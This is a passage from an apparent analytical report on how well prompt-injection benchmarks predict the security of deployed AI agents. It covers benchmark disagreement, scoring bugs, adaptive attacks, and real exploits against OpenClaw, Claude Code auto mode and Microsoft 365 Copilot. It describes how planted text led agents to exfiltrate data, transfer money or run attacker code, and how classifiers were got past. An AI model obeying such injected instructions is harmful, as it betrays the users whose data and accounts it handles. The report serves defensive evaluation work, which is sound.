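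| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

To measure agreement across all four, the team used Kendall's W. For m benchmarks and n models, add up each model's ranks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If there are no ties,

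W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Kendall's W is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models in the same order. Unrelated rankings from four benchmarks give 0.25 on average. Li and colleagues got 0.10 for the 11 models with complete data, and unrelated rankings would produce a W at least that high 94% of the time. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks, so the rankings were, if anything, slightly opposed.

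The benchmarks disagree partly because they measure different risks. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests from users without making it any better at ignoring planted text. AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench both rank Grok 4.20 as the least safe of the 11 models, but in the published figures their rankings of the other ten correlate at only about 0.08. A buyer worried about prompt injection would learn more by comparing AgentDojo with InjecAgent.

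On InjecAgent, no attack succeeded against ten of the 12 models. Attacks succeeded once in 50 attempts against Grok 4.20 and 21 times against Llama 4 Maverick. The ten models at zero account for 45 ties among the 66 pairs of models. Li and colleagues compared benchmarks with a version of Kendall's coefficient that counts the pairs of models both benchmarks rank in the same order, subtracts those they rank in opposite orders, and adjusts for ties. With so many ties in only one of the two benchmarks, the coefficient could not have exceeded 0.59 here, even if the benchmarks had agreed on every remaining pair.

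The coefficient calculated from the published table is −0.25. But ten of the 21 untied pairs depend on the single attack that worked against Grok. If that attack had failed, the coefficient would have been 0.04. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether prompt injection benchmarks agree.

### Opposite scores for GPT-5.4

AgentDojo scores for the same model can also differ widely between studies. Li and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate against GPT-5.4, while in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* the same model resisted every attack through tool outputs. The two teams may have used different payloads, and in the second study the agent could avoid the payload by not calling the attacker's tool. Still, other pairs of AgentDojo results for the same model are much closer.

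*Kairos* (2026), a paper on a defense, also tested GPT-4.1 without any defense, which provides one comparison. Another comes from the documentation for Inspect, an evaluation framework with its own version of the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, which lists results for two models alongside the original ones.

| Model | First result | Second result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3% (original AgentDojo) | 8.5% (Inspect version) | 1.2 points |
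| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% (*The Surface You Test*) | 47.0% (*Kairos*) | 7.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 47.7% (original AgentDojo) | 31.4% (Inspect version) | 16.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% (*The Surface You Test*) | 100% (Li and colleagues) | 100 points |

A 16-point difference is large for the same version of GPT-4o under the same type of attack. The Inspect version of AgentDojo runs its own agent loop and has 14 attacker goals in the workspace suite, compared with six in the original paper, so results labeled "AgentDojo" may come from different tests. But these differences are not enough to explain a gap of 100 points.

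Li and colleagues calculate the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" value, which is correct only if a value of 1 means that the agent resisted the attack. In the original paper, Debenedetti and colleagues describe the security function as checking whether the attacker's goal has been met. *SPA* (2026), a paper on another defense, likewise counts an attack as successful when this check reports that the attacker's goal was met. Li and colleagues list the same suites as the Inspect version, whose documentation defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but then adds the opposite measure, "targeted attack success rate", in parentheses. We can't tell from these descriptions whether a value of 1 meant resistance or a successful attack in Li and colleagues' experiment, so we can say only that the two figures for GPT-5.4 conflict.

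Li and colleagues consider the 100% scores genuine. They say the three models with this score are highly capable agents that follow all instructions, including injected ones, but the same three models ignored the injected instructions in all 50 InjecAgent cases. Li and colleagues also point out that four of AgentDojo's suites rank the models similarly, with Kendall coefficients of 0.76 to 0.92. This shows that the ranking is not just noise, but suites scored by the same rule would agree even if the rule were wrong.

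The conflict matters because the study's main result, that the rankings are unrelated, depends heavily on the AgentDojo scores. Recalculated from the published table with a correction for ties, W is 0.19 with AgentDojo and 0.57 without it, while unrelated rankings would average 0.25 and 0.33 respectively. The 0.57 is still weak evidence that the other three benchmarks agree, because about half of that agreement comes from Grok ranking last on all of them.

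### Attacks that never arrive

An error inside a single benchmark may be harder to notice than a conflict between two teams' published numbers. Shaw audited one injection benchmark with 43 attack scenarios and found that 39 of the payloads (91%) had never reached the agent. The software planted a payload only if a free-text field in the scenario matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it ran the scenario without that payload, gave no warning, and counted the run as an attack. The agent saw only the existing default content, so the results came from one fixed payload repeated dozens of times.

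The scoring error described earlier was in this same benchmark. It misclassified 53 of 258 recorded attack runs, which raised the attack success rate from 1.2% to 21.7%. The scoring could count an agent as hijacked when it ignored the payload and did the user's task, but would count it as safe if it did nothing. Because this kind of error penalizes models that are good at the user's task, it can change how models rank as well as their rates.

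Undelivered payloads usually make a model look safer than it is, and careless scoring can make it look less safe. A reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether either has happened. In the most extreme case, an open model with a reported attack success rate of 62.8% scored 0% after Shaw corrected the test. It read the planted text in 41 of the 43 attacks and never followed it. (With 41 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.)

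Shaw examined only one benchmark, so the audit doesn't show how common these errors are. The US standards agency NIST reports that its AI center, CAISI, fixed various bugs in AgentDojo's default attack scenarios before using the benchmark. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes how AgentDojo can miss successful attacks, the opposite of the scoring error Shaw found. If the attacker wants the agent to forward all of the user's unread emails, AgentDojo counts the attack as a success only if the attacker receives an exact copy of every one. It counts the attack as a failure if the agent leaks most of the emails but not all, or makes a typo in the address.

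Some researchers now publish enough detail to rule out such problems. *Render Before Reading* (2026) supplements AgentDojo's strict count with a relaxed one that includes attempts at the harmful action with wrong or incomplete arguments. *GRAD* (2026) reports a delivery rate alongside the attack success rate. In a test of DeepSeek Flash without a defense, all 70 payloads arrived and one succeeded (1.4%), so missing payloads can't explain the low success rate.

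Other benchmarks may depend on details that should not matter. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), researchers added threatening words to tool names without changing the attack. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate changed by only half a point when they renamed a tool that the attack required (95% confidence interval −3.7 to 2.5). The rate shifted much more on MCPTox and another benchmark, ASB. AgentDojo's rate seems more reliable, at least in this respect.

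### What noise does to a correlation

Two benchmarks can be free of errors, measure exactly the same thing and still appear to disagree, because each tests a limited number of cases. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect in 1904:

measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

A benchmark's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models rather than from chance. If a benchmark has N independent cases and a model's true attack success rate is p, chance adds a variance of p(1 − p)/N to that model's score.

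Suppose two benchmarks have a true correlation of 1 and use 50 cases each. On both, the models' true rates average 4%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The true variance is 0.02² = 0.0004, and chance adds about 0.00076, so each benchmark's reliability is 0.0004 / 0.00116, or 0.34. Since both have the same reliability, the measured correlation will also be about 0.34 rather than 1.

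| True attack success rates of the models | Cases per benchmark | Expected measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average 30%, standard deviation 20 points | 50 | 0.92 |
| Average 4%, standard deviation 2 points | 50 | 0.34 |
| Average 4%, standard deviation 2 points | 500 | 0.84 |
| Average 4%, standard deviation 2 points | 2,000 | 0.95 |

A benchmark with 50 cases can rank a mix of strong and weak models quite well, but not strong models with similar scores. The same benchmark can therefore become worse at ranking models as developers improve them. Real benchmarks also tend to rank models less reliably than the table suggests for their size, because many of their cases share a payload or user task and so are not independent.

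Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the measured one by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Coppock and Green made this kind of correction when they compared laboratory and field results. The correction assumes that chance errors in the two tests are unrelated, and it becomes unstable when reliability is low. It is exact only for ordinary (Pearson) correlations, though noise weakens rank correlations in a similar way.

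Noise in benchmark scores lowers the measured correlation between benchmarks (attenuation), which is a reason to be cautious about claims that they disagree. But a buyer who has only the noisy scores still can't rely on the ranking. If most of its variation is chance, the top-ranked model may not be the safest, whatever the true correlation between the benchmarks.

### When every model scores zero

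In the study by Li and colleagues, nearly every model scored zero on InjecAgent, so the benchmark could not rank them. This is a floor effect, an extreme case of low reliability. It occurred even with InjecAgent's "enhanced" attacks, which the team had switched to because most models scored near zero on the basic ones. A score of zero in 50 attempts is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 7%, so the ten tied models could differ quite a lot.

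Defenses are also hard to evaluate when the attack success rate is already near zero. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls against a list of permitted ones, using 20 cases from AgentDojo's banking suite and two current models. No attack succeeded even without the gateway, so the gateway could not lower the success rate. It did reduce the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed, from 100% to 80%. The models had not ignored every payload, however, because during the attacks the gateway blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker.

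Adding more test cases reduces noise but may not help distinguish between models that all score near zero. If an attack is too weak to work on any of them, repeating it 10,000 times won't show which is most vulnerable to a stronger attack. An attack's wording can greatly affect its success rate. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tried several wordings on GPT-4o with AgentDojo's tasks. InjecAgent's wording succeeded 5.7% of the time, and their own "important message" wording succeeded 57.7% of the time.

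Stronger attacks can reveal differences between models that weaker ones miss. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares AgentDojo's fixed attacks with adaptive ones. When one filter protected the agent, the fixed attacks never succeeded against either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 5.1% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

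In *AutoDojo*, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed attacks in five of nine setups with GPT-4o-mini and slightly less often in the other four. The largest increases came where a defense had stopped most of the fixed attacks. For example, the attack success rate rose from 0.0% to 28.0% with the filter and from 12.6% to 33.4% with another defense. The filter had the lowest rate of the nine setups against fixed attacks but only the fourth lowest against adaptive ones, so a buyer who relied on the fixed-attack results would not have chosen the best defense against adaptive attacks.

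Shaw describes an earlier study in which Zhan and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break eight defenses against indirect injection, succeeding more than half the time. By Shaw's account, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) extended the finding to jailbreaks and showed that defenses that look strong against fixed attacks routinely fail against attackers who know how the defenses work.

New attacks can change a model's score as much as they change a defense's. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* summarizes an exercise in which the American and British AI safety institutes wrote new attacks for AgentDojo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had resisted older attacks fairly well, but the new ones raised the measured attack success rate from 11% to 81%. The model is now old, but the example shows how far a score from a fixed set of attacks can be from what a capable attacker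 achieves.

Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2024. They wrote that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops one specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Many researchers still use its standard fixed attack. That is the only attack included in the Inspect version, and according to that version's documentation, the two government institutes have developed better attacks but have not released them. A model may also recognize a well-known test and behave differently than it would in real use.

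Changing the attacker can also reverse the ranking of models, as Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, did with three Claude models. But the results of adaptive tests depend on the attacker's skill and budget. The b³ team's selected attacks scored about three times as high as the weaker set it released. If one laboratory reports a 5% attack success rate against its own adaptive attacker and another reports 10% against a different one, the second model may have faced a better attacker. To rank models by adaptive attacks, a tester needs to use the same attacker on each model, with the same number of attempts and the same information about the model.

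### Attacks that no benchmark includes

Benchmarks can agree with each other and still leave out attacks that agents face. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, examined nine injection benchmarks and found that most covered only a small part of the range of possible attacks. They classified attacks in nine ways, each with two categories, including whether the user can see the payload, whether the attack takes effect immediately or only under some condition, and whether it tries to change the agent's memory or other lasting state.

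Combining the benchmarks improves coverage. Nine properties with two categories each give 144 pairwise combinations, such as a hidden payload that also changes the agent's memory. Together, the nine benchmarks leave 13% of these untested, or about 19, most of which involve the rarer categories. This may overstate their coverage, since a benchmark can include every pair of categories but still miss most of the 512 ways to combine all nine properties. But some of the missing combinations may not matter in practice.

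The team also used the scheme to generate new test cases by changing chosen properties of 40 cases in AgentDojo's workspace suite. When they ran the variants, some attacks succeeded that had failed in the original cases. A low score on the original 40 therefore did not reliably predict the results of even closely related attacks in the same environment.

Chang and colleagues warn against mistaking the number of samples in a benchmark for coverage, because thousands of samples may test only a handful of distinct properties. Adding more benchmarks does not necessarily add coverage either. Two benchmarks that contain only attacks that take effect immediately could rank models identically, and both rankings could still be wrong for an agent that keeps a payload in memory until a later session.

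Li and colleagues reviewed 40 agent safety benchmarks and report that nobody has validated their results against data on incidents in deployed systems. They also found that only five run agents in software containers or live environments, and that 24 measure safety without measuring usefulness, so an incompetent model can score well on those. Even if such benchmarks agreed perfectly, that would not show that they predict how deployed systems behave.

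## What happens when real products are attacked?

Researchers' successful attacks on real products often exploit the software around the model, which model-level scores don't cover. The success rate of attacks against ordinary users is unknown because there is no public count of the payloads their agents read.

### An agent with a real inbox and a wallet

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) came close to a field experiment in *LivePI*. They ran the assistant OpenClaw on a cloud server with a working Gmail account, test accounts on WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, a web browser, a folder of invented personal files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small real balance. The five attacker goals included emailing private information to an outsider, turning off the server's firewall and transferring money out of the wallet. An attack counted as successful only if the planted material influenced the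 agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged each run, and the team also checked for traces such as sent emails and transaction records.

| Entry point (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
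| Online tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Every attack through group chat worked on every model. Zhao and colleagues found a likely reason in OpenClaw's code. OpenClaw gives a group member's message the same label as a message from the agent's owner, while it labels text from emails and files as tool results. If a stranger in the chat asks for a money transfer, the request therefore reaches the model labeled as if it came from the owner. Since five models from five developers all failed in the same way, the scaffold is probably the cause, but only repeating the attacks with a corrected label would show how much of the effect the label explains.

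Group chat accounts for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Opus 4.6. Without it, the success rate falls to 1.9% (3 of 154) for Opus and 22.7% for Gemini. A tester who gave Opus only the poisoned emails, files and tutorials would have seen one success in 150 attempts and missed the group chat flaw. The five models rank in the same order with or without group chat, because the flaw adds 15 successes to each.

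The totals also depend on how many cases the team wrote for each entry point. Group chat makes up 9% of the cases. If half of the attacks on a company's agent came through group chat and the other rates stayed the same, about 51% would succeed against Opus and 61% against Gemini, so choosing Opus over Gemini would help much less than fixing the label.

Some of these numbers are very uncertain. Four successes in four repository cases are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%. In those cases, the harmful code runs when the agent installs or loads a software package, so the model doesn't have to obey any planted instruction. The 15 chat cases are five requests sent through three apps, and the team reports no repeated runs. GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5 differ by only one successful attack.

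Zhao and colleagues then gave the GPT-5.3-Codex agent a filter on incoming text and a rule-based check on tool calls. No attack succeeded, and the check interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. But the team had written seven of the rules to protect the resources its own attacks targeted. It also counted an attack as stopped if the check sent the action to a person for approval, although in practice that person might approve it.

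### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has measured how often people approve actions they should stop. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93% in March, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August.

Most of those commands were probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research vendor showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. That rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

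Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with automated checks. Probes scan tool results for injected instructions, and a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive or don't fit the user's request. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers had seen. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for Claude Code subscribers on August 14, 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

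To support the change, Anthropic published a prompt injection test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test had 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times. Outside the test, successful attacks would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Models and product | Attack success rate with approvals turned off | Attack success rate with automated review |
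|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and the results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were the same. This is good evidence that the models resist these attacks but almost no evidence about auto mode, which had only about two attacks to stop. With approvals turned off, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded, or about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced 720. A classifier that missed 11% of harmful actions, as in the experiment with paid testers, would stop both attacks 79% of the time, and one that missed half would stop both 25% of the time.

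Anthropic describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model. Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect both agents to a browser, so the test left out the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. The results for Codex are more informative about safeguards, because its automated review had many attacks to stop and cut the success rate by more than two-thirds. OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published, so the figure may already have been out of date.

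The classifier did worse when testers supplied the harmful actions themselves. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making the changes, but the classifier also improved on a set that Apollo withheld. These miss rates cover only the safeguard step in the chain from payload to harm. The Trajectory Labs test measured the whole chain, and for the Claude models nearly every attack failed at an earlier step.

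The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test had also been optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had revised them for Opus 5 or auto mode.

Nineteen days after Anthropic's post, security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi, 2026) disclosed in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a malicious website could get Claude Code to run an attacker's code. He reported that the attack succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in a small number of runs against the same model in the same mode.

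Both results can be correct, because an average over many scenarios can stay near zero even if one attack usually works. Suppose Trajectory Labs had included this attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked in seven of ten runs. The overall success rate would have been 7 in 730, or about 1%.

It is also debatable whether the attack was a prompt injection. Rehberger calls it one. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, at first treated it as one, but then agreed with a reader who pointed out that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. If so, even a perfect score for ignoring planted instructions would not have protected against the attack. Willison also highlights a few runs in which Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command. Testing the model and the classifier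 separately could easily miss a failure like this.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behavior was working as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026). Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the company considers auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that its position is that real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and controlling its network access. Rehberger gives users much the same advice.

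*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying earlier in the summer that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The August announcement was more careful and said that auto mode does not eliminate risk. Anthropic does not guarantee that auto mode will keep the attack success rate below a given limit, which matters to buyers who need one.

### Flaws in the software around the model

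Other disclosures involve more familiar software flaws. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Novee presented critical flaws in Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found them in the vendors' own code repositories, with the agents in their default configurations. A single GitHub issue from an outsider could start an attack. Possible results included stolen credentials and malicious code in software that other people install.

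Novee traced the flaws to hidden assumptions in the agents' harnesses about what to trust, and the vendors responded by changing software and settings. Anthropic released several patches. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended. OpenAI separated the stages of its automated workflow because an attacker's instructions could persist from one stage to the next. Arent writes in notes on the talk that a company that deploys an agent inherits all such assumptions in the agent's harness, usually without being able to see them.

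Some attacks need both the model and the software to fail. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An attacker could have used an email to extract internal data without the user clicking on anything. For the attack to work, the model had to follow the attacker's instructions, and the software around it had to let the data out. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

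To separate these failures, we can ask what the model did wrong and what the surrounding software did wrong.

| Case | The model | The surrounding software |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat in OpenClaw | Obeyed what looked like its owner's request | Labeled a stranger's message as the owner's |
| Rehberger's attack on Claude Code | Took an unsafe step, but followed no malicious instruction | Let the attacker's code run on the user's computer |
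| Novee's attack on Codex | Followed an attacker's instructions | Carried those instructions from one stage to the next |
| EchoLeak | Followed instructions in an email | Let internal data leave the company |

A model that reliably ignored planted instructions would have stopped EchoLeak, and so would software that kept the data inside the company. A different model probably wouldn't have helped in the group chat case, because nothing in the model's input showed that the request came from someone else. Model-level scores are therefore relevant to some of these failures but almost not at all to others, and a buyer can't tell from the score which kind its own agent is likely to have.

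These cases don't show which kind of failure is more common. Security researchers have good reason to look for software flaws, which vendors can patch and give an official identification number. A model that obeys one payload in 200 may cause more harm over a year, but researchers would have no single bug to report.

### What attackers have planted on the web

Researchers found all of these flaws, so the flaws show what attackers could do rather than what they are already doing. Google looked for evidence of actual attacks by searching the public web for known patterns of indirect prompt injection (*AI threats in the wild*, 2026). It used Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

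False positives were a serious problem because many pages that contain injection text are research papers or articles about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove these false positives. The remaining text included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away or influence search results, helpful guidance for AI systems, and some malicious attacks.

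Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that most of the malicious attacks seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners, who had not adopted the advanced methods in recent research. Some pages told agents to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought this simple injection was unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

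This is useful evidence about what an ordinary web agent might meet. If most payloads are as crude as these, benchmarks that use skilled attackers will overstate the average success rate. But the search could find only patterns Google already knew, so it was more likely to miss new and sophisticated attacks. It covered static pages and left out social media, where Google says people have also seen injections. A public web archive also excludes private emails, shared documents and company chats, which a targeted attacker would probably use.

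The search counted pages, not attacks on agents. A malicious page that no agent visits is harmless, while one on a popular site might reach thousands of agents a day. The number of payloads that agents read could therefore have changed by much more or much less than Google's 32% increase.

### Why incident counts give no rate

Suppose a company hears of ten incidents in which an agent like its own did what an attacker wanted. To turn this into an attack success rate, it would need two more numbers:

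expected reports = payloads read × P(harm per payload) × P(report | harm)

The table shows how much the answer depends on them. All the numbers are invented.

| Payloads that agents read | Share of harmful attacks reported | Harmful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% |

The highest rate is 10,000 times the lowest, although the number of reports is the same. An absence of reports is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that attacks fail, that nobody has tried any, or that nobody has noticed the ones that worked.

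Failed attacks are probably also more likely to be detected than successful ones. The Daily Claude (2026), a newsletter that follows user forums, describes a well-known website that served a payload to Claude Code, which detected it and refused to follow it. A successful attack may leave no such sign, as often happened in the public contest described earlier. If users mainly report the attacks their agents flag, a model that flags every payload it refuses could appear to be attacked more often than one that follows payloads without mentioning them.

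Ranking products by reported incidents requires less information than estimating their attack success rates, but the ranking can still be wrong. Suppose users report 12 incidents with product A and three with product B. If A's agents read ten times as many payloads as B's, and users of both products report the same share of incidents, A's attack success rate is only 40% of B's.

Attackers' effort can also distort the comparison. A popular product attracts more skilled attackers, who raise the success rate of attacks on it even if its model is no weaker. Rehberger built his attack for one model in one mode of one product, while whoever wrote a prank page may not have tested it on any agent. Counting each as one attempt would mix very different risks.

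Vendors have better data than outsiders, but their figures can have similar problems. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These figures come from real use, but they cover all kinds of harmful actions, not specifically prompt injection. They are also shares of flagged sessions, so without the flagging rates, we can't tell which mode had harmful sessions more often overall. For example, if the systems flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions, they would have caught serious harm in 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse.

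To find out whether model-level scores predict incidents, researchers would need incident rates for several models with comparable exposure. Li and colleagues found that none of the 40 benchmarks they reviewed had been validated this way. Neither LivePI nor Google's search provides these rates, because LivePI used attacks written by its own researchers and Google's search did not measure what agents did.

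Even a vendor with complete logs would need a lot of data to compare two strong models. If attacks succeed 0.05% of the time against one and 0.1% against the other, the vendor would need about 47,000 recorded payloads per model, by the usual formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. It would also have to recognize those payloads in its logs, including the ones its detectors missed at the time.

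## How can a team check whether a model's score holds for its own agent?

Incident reports can't show how well a model's score predicts an agent's behavior, so a team has to test this itself. It can run a bridging study, which tests the same payloads on the same models twice, first in single model calls and then through the team's own agent. If everything else stays the same, any difference between the results comes from the agent or from chance.

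### Before the first run

The team should first write down the claim it wants to test. Testing whether single calls show which model is safest requires several models, but the predicted rates don't have to be accurate. One model may be enough to test whether single calls predict the agent's attack success rate, or show that it stays below a limit, but this requires many more scenarios. A team that chooses its claim after seeing the results may be tempted to report a good rank correlation because the rates disagreed.

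The team then lists the entry points that an attacker can reach. For the agent that checks vendors, outsiders might write in the checklist, in emails, or in database fields that vendors fill in themselves. If the company installs third-party tools, the list includes the tools' descriptions. Published threat lists can help the team notice what it has forgotten. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces categories from the security foundation OWASP's top ten for agents, such as poisoned memory, compromised suppliers and insecure messages between agents. OWASP's *Input threats* lists forged or altered agent messages separately from prompt injection. These categories are general, so the team still has to work out who can write to each entry point in its own agent.

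### Running the same attacks twice

To prepare the single calls, the team can follow Kurakin and colleagues. They run each model in the agent on a clean version of every task, add the payload when the outside text arrives, and score the model's next response. If a model never reaches the entry point in the clean run, the team has to write the missing steps and should analyze those cases separately.

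Next, the team runs the whole agent from the user's request, with the payload in the same email or file. The team should include the payloads that failed in the single calls. Otherwise the two rates would cover different attacks, and the team would miss payloads that work only over several steps.

The team first runs the agent with the safeguards off. For each run, software logs the steps described earlier: whether the agent reached the payload, whether the model obeyed it, and whether the agent completed the attacker's action. The team also has to check that the payloads arrived and that the scoring is correct. Reading transcripts helps with both, and NIST recommends it for catching models that cheat on evaluations.

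The team then turns the safeguards on and repeats the agent runs, along with ordinary tasks that contain no attack, to check whether the safeguards make the agent fail at normal work. Shaw reports that one of 43 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra without a defense. Adding a second model to review each tool call did not improve security, but the share of ordinary tasks that failed rose to 11.5%.

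The last step is to use adaptive attacks. A useful precaution is to score attacks on tasks that weren't used to tune them. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, American and British testers developed their attacks on a random part of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and measured success on the rest. Developing attacks on single calls takes few resources, but a team should also let the attacker revise them against the full agent, because the attacker can't learn what the safeguards block any other way. The team should test every model with the same attacker and the same number of attempts.

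### An example with six models

Suppose a team tests six models on 200 scenarios, running each scenario five times per model with the safeguards off. The invented results below are percentages of each model's 1,000 runs.

| Model | Obeyed in single calls | Agent reached the payload | Agent obeyed | Agent completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | 95.0% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| B | 5.0% | 60.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
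| C | 8.0% | 55.0% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| D | 14.0% | 70.0% | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| E | 22.0% | 80.0% | 17.6% | 15.0% |
| F | 40.0% | 65.0% | 26.0% | 18.2% |

Model A is safest in the single calls but only third in the agent, behind B and C. The other three models keep their places. When there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A moves two places, and B and C move one each, so Σd² is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the coefficient is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83.

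With only six models, that coefficient doesn't pass the usual 5% significance test. Six models can be ranked in 720 orders, and 21 of them would agree with the single-call order at least this well. If the two rankings were unrelated, agreement or disagreement this strong would occur 5.8% of the time. The coefficient would have to reach about 0.89 to pass, and even then the two safest models could be in the wrong order.

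The logged steps show why the models rank differently in the agent than in single calls. Models B to F obeyed the same share of the payloads they reached as they did in single calls. B, for example, obeyed 30 of 600, or 5%. These models were safer in the agent because they often missed the payload or failed to finish the attack. Model A reached almost every payload and obeyed 57 of 950, or 6%, twice its single-call rate. If it had obeyed only 3%, its attack success rate would have been about 2.7%, close to B's.

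The team can investigate A further by replaying, as single calls, a random sample of the contexts in which the agent read a payload. If A again obeys about 6% of the time, the original single calls used unrepresentative contexts, which the team can replace. If A obeys only 3% of the time, something else probably differs between the tests, such as the model's settings or how the team counts obedience.

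As with product safeguards, a team can't convert single-call scores into agent rates by multiplying them by a fixed factor. For models B to F, the agent's rate is on average about 0.53 times the single-call rate. Multiplying A's single-call rate by 0.53 gives 1.6%, less than a third of its actual agent rate of 5.4%.

### How many runs are enough

The earlier formula for independent attempts also shows how many runs a study needs. To have a 95% chance of at least one success when the true rate is 2%, the team needs

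n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

or 149 runs. A team that stops after 50 would see no success 36% of the time.

The same formula gives an upper limit when no attack succeeds. After 720 independent failures, as many as in the test of Claude Code's auto mode, the 95% upper limit is about 0.4%. But those attempts were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios. If a model always responds to a scenario in the same way, the repeats add nothing, and the limit is about 4%. In general, m repeats of each scenario are worth roughly

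effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between repeats of the same scenario.

| Correlation between repeats | Effective runs | 95% upper limit after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 (always agree) | 72 | 4.1% |

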